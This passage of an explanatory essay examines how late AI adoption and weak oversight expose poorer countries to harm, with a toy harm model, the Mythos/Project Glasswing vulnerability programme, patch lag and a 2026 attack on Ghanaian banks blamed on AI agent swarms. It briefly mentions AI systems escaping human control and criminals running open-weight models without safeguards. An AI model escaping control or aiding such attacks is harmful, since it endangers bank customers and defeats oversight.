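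The buffer helps only if people use it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build this kind of resilience uneven and largely untested. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once, and doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

### Why late could be more dangerous

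Earlier technologies spread slowly, which gave governments in poorer countries time to prepare, even if many didn't use that time. AI reaches these countries almost immediately and may be in common use within a few years. Unless regulators also move faster, the period of unsupervised use grows.

Late adopters may also start on a larger scale. Rich countries began with weak chatbots that people mostly used for small tasks, and their regulators could learn as the models improved. A social-security agency that buys its first AI system in 2030 may get an agent that can decide a million claims in its first year. The agent will probably be better than anything available in 2025, but a mistake in it would affect far more people before anyone noticed.

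Some countries also benefit more from waiting than others. Cheaper models often have weaker safeguards in African languages, and an organisation with little money may keep its first model for years, leaving it with an outdated model even though it adopted late.

### A simple model of harm

Both arguments fit into one equation. In each year, the expected harm is the amount of AI use, times the harm per use without oversight, times the share of that harm that oversight fails to prevent. Adding up the years gives

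H = Σ U(t) × h(t) × (1 − s(t))

where *U(t)* is the number of uses in year *t*, *h(t)* is the average harm per use if nobody oversees it, and *s(t)* is the share of harm that oversight prevents.

Arvia and Belora are invented countries of the same size, and their numbers are invented too. In each country, AI makes 1 million important decisions in its first year of use, 2 million in its second, and so on. Until a country has adequate oversight, 100 of every million decisions cause serious harm. Adequate oversight prevents 80 percent of that harm. Arvia is rich, starts using AI in 2025 and can oversee it adequately from 2029. Belora's regulator will be ready in 2037 whether AI reaches the country slowly or quickly.

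| | Use begins | Adequate oversight | Unsupervised years | Serious harms in the first nine years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 2025 | 2029 | 4 | 1,700 |
| Belora, slow spread | 2035 | 2037 | 2 | 1,140 |
| Belora, fast spread | 2028 | 2037 | 9 | 4,500 |

Each row covers the same 45 million decisions. With slow spread, Belora makes 3 million of them without oversight and 42 million with it, so the total is 3 × 100 + 42 × 20 = 1,140. This is lower than Arvia's total even though the technology hasn't improved. With fast spread, Belora makes all 45 million decisions before the regulator is ready. Cutting Belora's adoption lag from ten years to three adds seven unsupervised years and nearly quadruples the harm.

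The model leaves out the benefits of AI. Fast spread gives Belora seven more years of use, so if AI prevents more errors than it causes, as Penda's tool in Nairobi seems to, delaying it would also hurt people. Belora would do better to speed up its regulator. If oversight were ready in 2033 instead of 2037, the total with fast spread would fall from 4,500 to 2,100.

### How quickly must AI get safer?

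Suppose models improve, so that harm per use falls by the same percentage every year in both countries. Let *q* be each year's harm per use as a share of the previous year's. With fast spread, Belora starts three years after Arvia, so its first users already have safer models. Its total is lower than Arvia's if

q³ × (1 + 2q + 3q² + … + 9q⁸) < (1 + 2q + 3q² + 4q³) + 0.2 × (5q⁴ + … + 9q⁸)

The left side is Belora's nine unsupervised years. The right side is Arvia's four unsupervised years, followed by five in which oversight misses a fifth of the harm. The two sides are equal when *q* is about 0.81, so harm per use has to fall by more than 19 percent a year. The table shows how this threshold changes if Belora starts earlier or later but still takes nine years to develop oversight.

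| Belora starts after Arvia by | Yearly fall in harm per use needed | Time for harm per use to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 1.8 years |
| 3 years | 19% | 3.3 years |
| 10 years | 8% | 8.3 years |

A short delay leaves little time for the technology to improve, so it has to improve faster for late arrival to be safer. It also has to improve faster if AI is more dangerous in Belora to begin with, perhaps because models handle its languages badly. If harm per use there is always one and a half times Arvia's, a three-year delay makes Belora safer only when harm falls by about 26 percent a year.

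Nobody has measured *h* well enough to say whether it is falling this quickly. Results on some safety tests have improved faster. In tests by Akinode and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to harmful requests in African languages about 60 percent less often than GPT-4o, which came out around a year and a half earlier. But harm per use also depends on what people use AI for, so it could rise even as models improve if a country moves from using AI for homework to using it for benefit claims.

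### Falling computing costs and the leaders' head start

The model also leaves out harm from AI used in other countries. Whether a country gets any warning of an attack from abroad depends on the way dangerous abilities spread.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the cost of training models to explain why some developers reach an ability later than others. Better chips and algorithms let more organisations afford to train a model with a given ability (the *access effect*). They also let each organisation train a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). The largest investor therefore reaches a new ability first, and by the time a medium-sized one reaches it, the largest has a better model.

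For example, suppose a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls to a third every year. An organisation with $10 million could afford it after

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A four-year buffer would be useful, but criminals don't have to train their own model if they can download an open-weight one. The buffer lasts only until the fastest developer willing to publish its weights catches up with the frontier. For cyber capabilities in 2026, that took four to seven months.

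Toner thinks using frontier models to protect against anything less advanced will work to some extent in some cases. This protection isn't automatic, because someone still has to build the defence and get it to the people who need it.

### When can a head start protect other countries?

For software flaws, the leaders' head start protects a user if

time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time for the user to install the fix < time until attackers have the same ability

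This is most likely when the product's maker sends the fix directly to users. If Google repairs a flaw in a phone's software, a user in Lilongwe may get the repair overnight without knowing about it, provided the phone is new enough to receive updates. It is least likely for software that a small local firm wrote for one bank, because nobody abroad is looking for flaws in it.

Toner's biology examples vary in the same way. If every company that makes DNA to order screens its orders for dangerous sequences, the screening protects even people in countries without such a company, but a stockpile of masks protects only people who can get them.

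A head start helps much less with ordinary mistakes, such as misreading X-rays from an old machine, because someone has to test for those locally.

### Who got the strongest cyber models in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws largely on its own. In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote that Mythos could do this in every major operating system and web browser, even when the user wasn't an expert. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI also restricted access to a version of GPT-5.5 made for cybersecurity.

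This was close to a deliberate use of an adaptation buffer. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all American, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. British banks got access at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly.

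In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries. Thirteen are high-income, and India is the only lower-income one. None are in Africa or Latin America.

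Anthropic's announcement didn't name the new organisations, so an Indian bank or government body may be among them. There is no public sign that a central bank, ministry or national computer emergency team in any other lower-income country had access by then. In April, FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for people who work on financial services for the poor, said it was unclear how or whether the protection would reach small lenders and mobile-money companies.

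Rich countries also had trouble getting access. The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reported that euro-area finance ministers demanded access after finding that no EU institution had it. In June the EU's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating terms, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. If the EU had to negotiate for months, Malawi would probably have had to wait longer. Access can also end suddenly. Anthropic has reported that the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

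Anthropic had reasons to be selective. Every new user increases the risk that the model will leak or be misused, and Anthropic said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also chose partners whose software many others depend on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, many of whom presumably live in countries with no partner. When Microsoft fixes Windows, for example, a bank in Accra that runs it also benefits.

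But this kind of protection doesn't cover local software. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), warns of a widening "global security divide". Banks in developing economies use much of the same software as banks in rich ones, but they have fewer staff to defend it and less access to the best defensive tools. They also rely more on small suppliers for custom-made financial software, which can take longer to patch. So far, however, AI is less effective at attacking custom-made systems.

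Giving an emergency team in Lilongwe access to Mythos would only partly close this divide. If the model found 500 flaws in Malawi's banking software, engineers would have to check and repair them, so the team would need money for engineers at least as much as it needed the model.

### How far did fixing trail finding?

*Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under seven weeks. By then, progress depended on how quickly people could check, report and fix the flaws.

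When the security company VulnCheck looked at the results about five months after the launch, Anthropic had claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were on its public list and 202 were marked as fixed. By 2 November, seven months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, leaving about seven in eight with no known fix.

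These counts probably understate the number of fixes. The list covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies fixed in their own private code, and Anthropic may not hear about every fix. Many of the 26,153 findings were probably still awaiting confirmation. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier thought the low number of fixes was strange and criticised Anthropic for releasing too little detail for outsiders to check.

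Open-source maintainers were already under strain. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes a growing flood of bug reports, many written by AI. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The donations come to less than $800 for each flaw Anthropic had reported by November. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write fixes, but a person still has to review and release each fix.

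A released fix also protects only the users who install it. It can increase the risk to everyone else, because attackers can use a model such as GLM 5.3 to work out the flaw from the fix and build a working attack. A bank that takes three months to install updates may therefore be in more danger after the fix is released than before.

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Some organisations used this head start well, but many flaws in open-source software were on course to remain unrepaired when it ended. The users who install updates last are the most exposed.

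### The attack on Ghana's banks

On 27 November 2026, customers of at least four banks in Ghana, a lower-middle-income country, began having trouble with mobile banking. Some also couldn't use the short codes that let people bank from a basic phone. The problems lasted several days, according to *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The next day, the governor of the Bank of Ghana spoke of "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents divide the work of breaking into a system.

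No technical report has settled whether AI agents caused the disruption. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) reported that the central bank had blamed such agents, but The New Statesman wrote that the bank hadn't confirmed that the attackers used AI.

The central bank quickly put a temporary cap on withdrawals from bank accounts and mobile-money wallets, and it investigated the attacks with the country's Cyber Security Authority, the banks and the national payment system (allAfrica, 2026). It also told banks to use better fraud-monitoring tools and expanded a shared security command centre (The New Statesman, *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services*, 2026). By early December the attacks were largely contained, and the central bank said customers' deposits were safe.

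The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes ways to measure how well a society can handle advanced AI, distinguishes coping with a shock from adapting to it. The caps were a way of coping that protected deposits but kept people who save on their phones from withdrawing their money freely. The command centre is closer to adaptation, though it is too new to judge.

Access to Mythos might not have prevented the attack. GhanaWeb explains that agent swarms can use valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and no software fix would stop that. A bank would need to notice that a valid password was being misused.

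Ghana's losses from cyber incidents had been growing before November. The country recorded 4,938 incidents and losses of about 209.7 million cedis in the first nine months of 2026, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026). In all of 2025, the country recorded 4,604 incidents and losses of 22.5 million cedis. The average loss per incident therefore rose almost ninefold. The figures cover every kind of cyber incident and don't show how many involved AI, and a few very large thefts could explain much of the rise.

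Ghana had a central bank with the power to limit transactions and a national cybersecurity agency. *Too Small to Save* (Ogden, 2026), an opinion piece, calls the overall response to AI-enabled attacks in low- and middle-income countries "materially indistinguishable from zero". That understates Ghana's response, but many poorer countries have fewer resources to respond with.

### Can weak oversight in one country harm others?

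The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, argued that rich countries have to help poorer ones defend themselves because the financial system is interconnected. "If there is a big weakness, it will be utilized," she said, according to The Next Web. Her prediction is reasonable, but much of the evidence for harm across borders is still thin.

**Unpatched systems.** In July 2024, a ransomware attack on a technology supplier stopped payments at nearly 300 small banks across rural India, according to FinDev Gateway. The case shows that one weak supplier can disrupt hundreds of institutions, but the damage stayed inside India and there is no sign that AI was involved. Ogden suggests that attackers could also use a small lender to reach the larger bank where it keeps its money, and from there banks abroad. That is plausible, but it remains conjecture for AI-enabled attacks.

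**Fraud.** Criminal groups in Myanmar and Cambodia have cheated people around the world since before generative AI. Adrian and colleagues say that AI makes convincing fake voices, documents and messages cheap to produce in large numbers, and these groups very likely use it. It is much less clear that better AI oversight in either country would stop them, since the larger problem is that the police don't shut them down.

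Someone could rent servers in a country with no AI rules, run an open-weight model without its safeguards, and sell access to criminals everywhere. Good evidence that weak AI oversight leads to this is hard to find. It may not be worth the trouble, because criminals can get what they need more easily. The New Statesman's *AI agents launch low-cost cyberattacks against financial systems* (2026) quotes the head of a Ghanaian payments company as saying that a person with a laptop and a cloud account can set an agent to work for $200 a month. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so stricter checks on customers there would probably do more to prevent this than new hosting rules in Malawi.

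The shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that such harm is rare. The IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024) notes that many countries, particularly developing ones, don't formally require firms to report cyber incidents. A bank whose systems attackers used to reach other targets might not know, and even if it did, it might have no duty to tell anyone.
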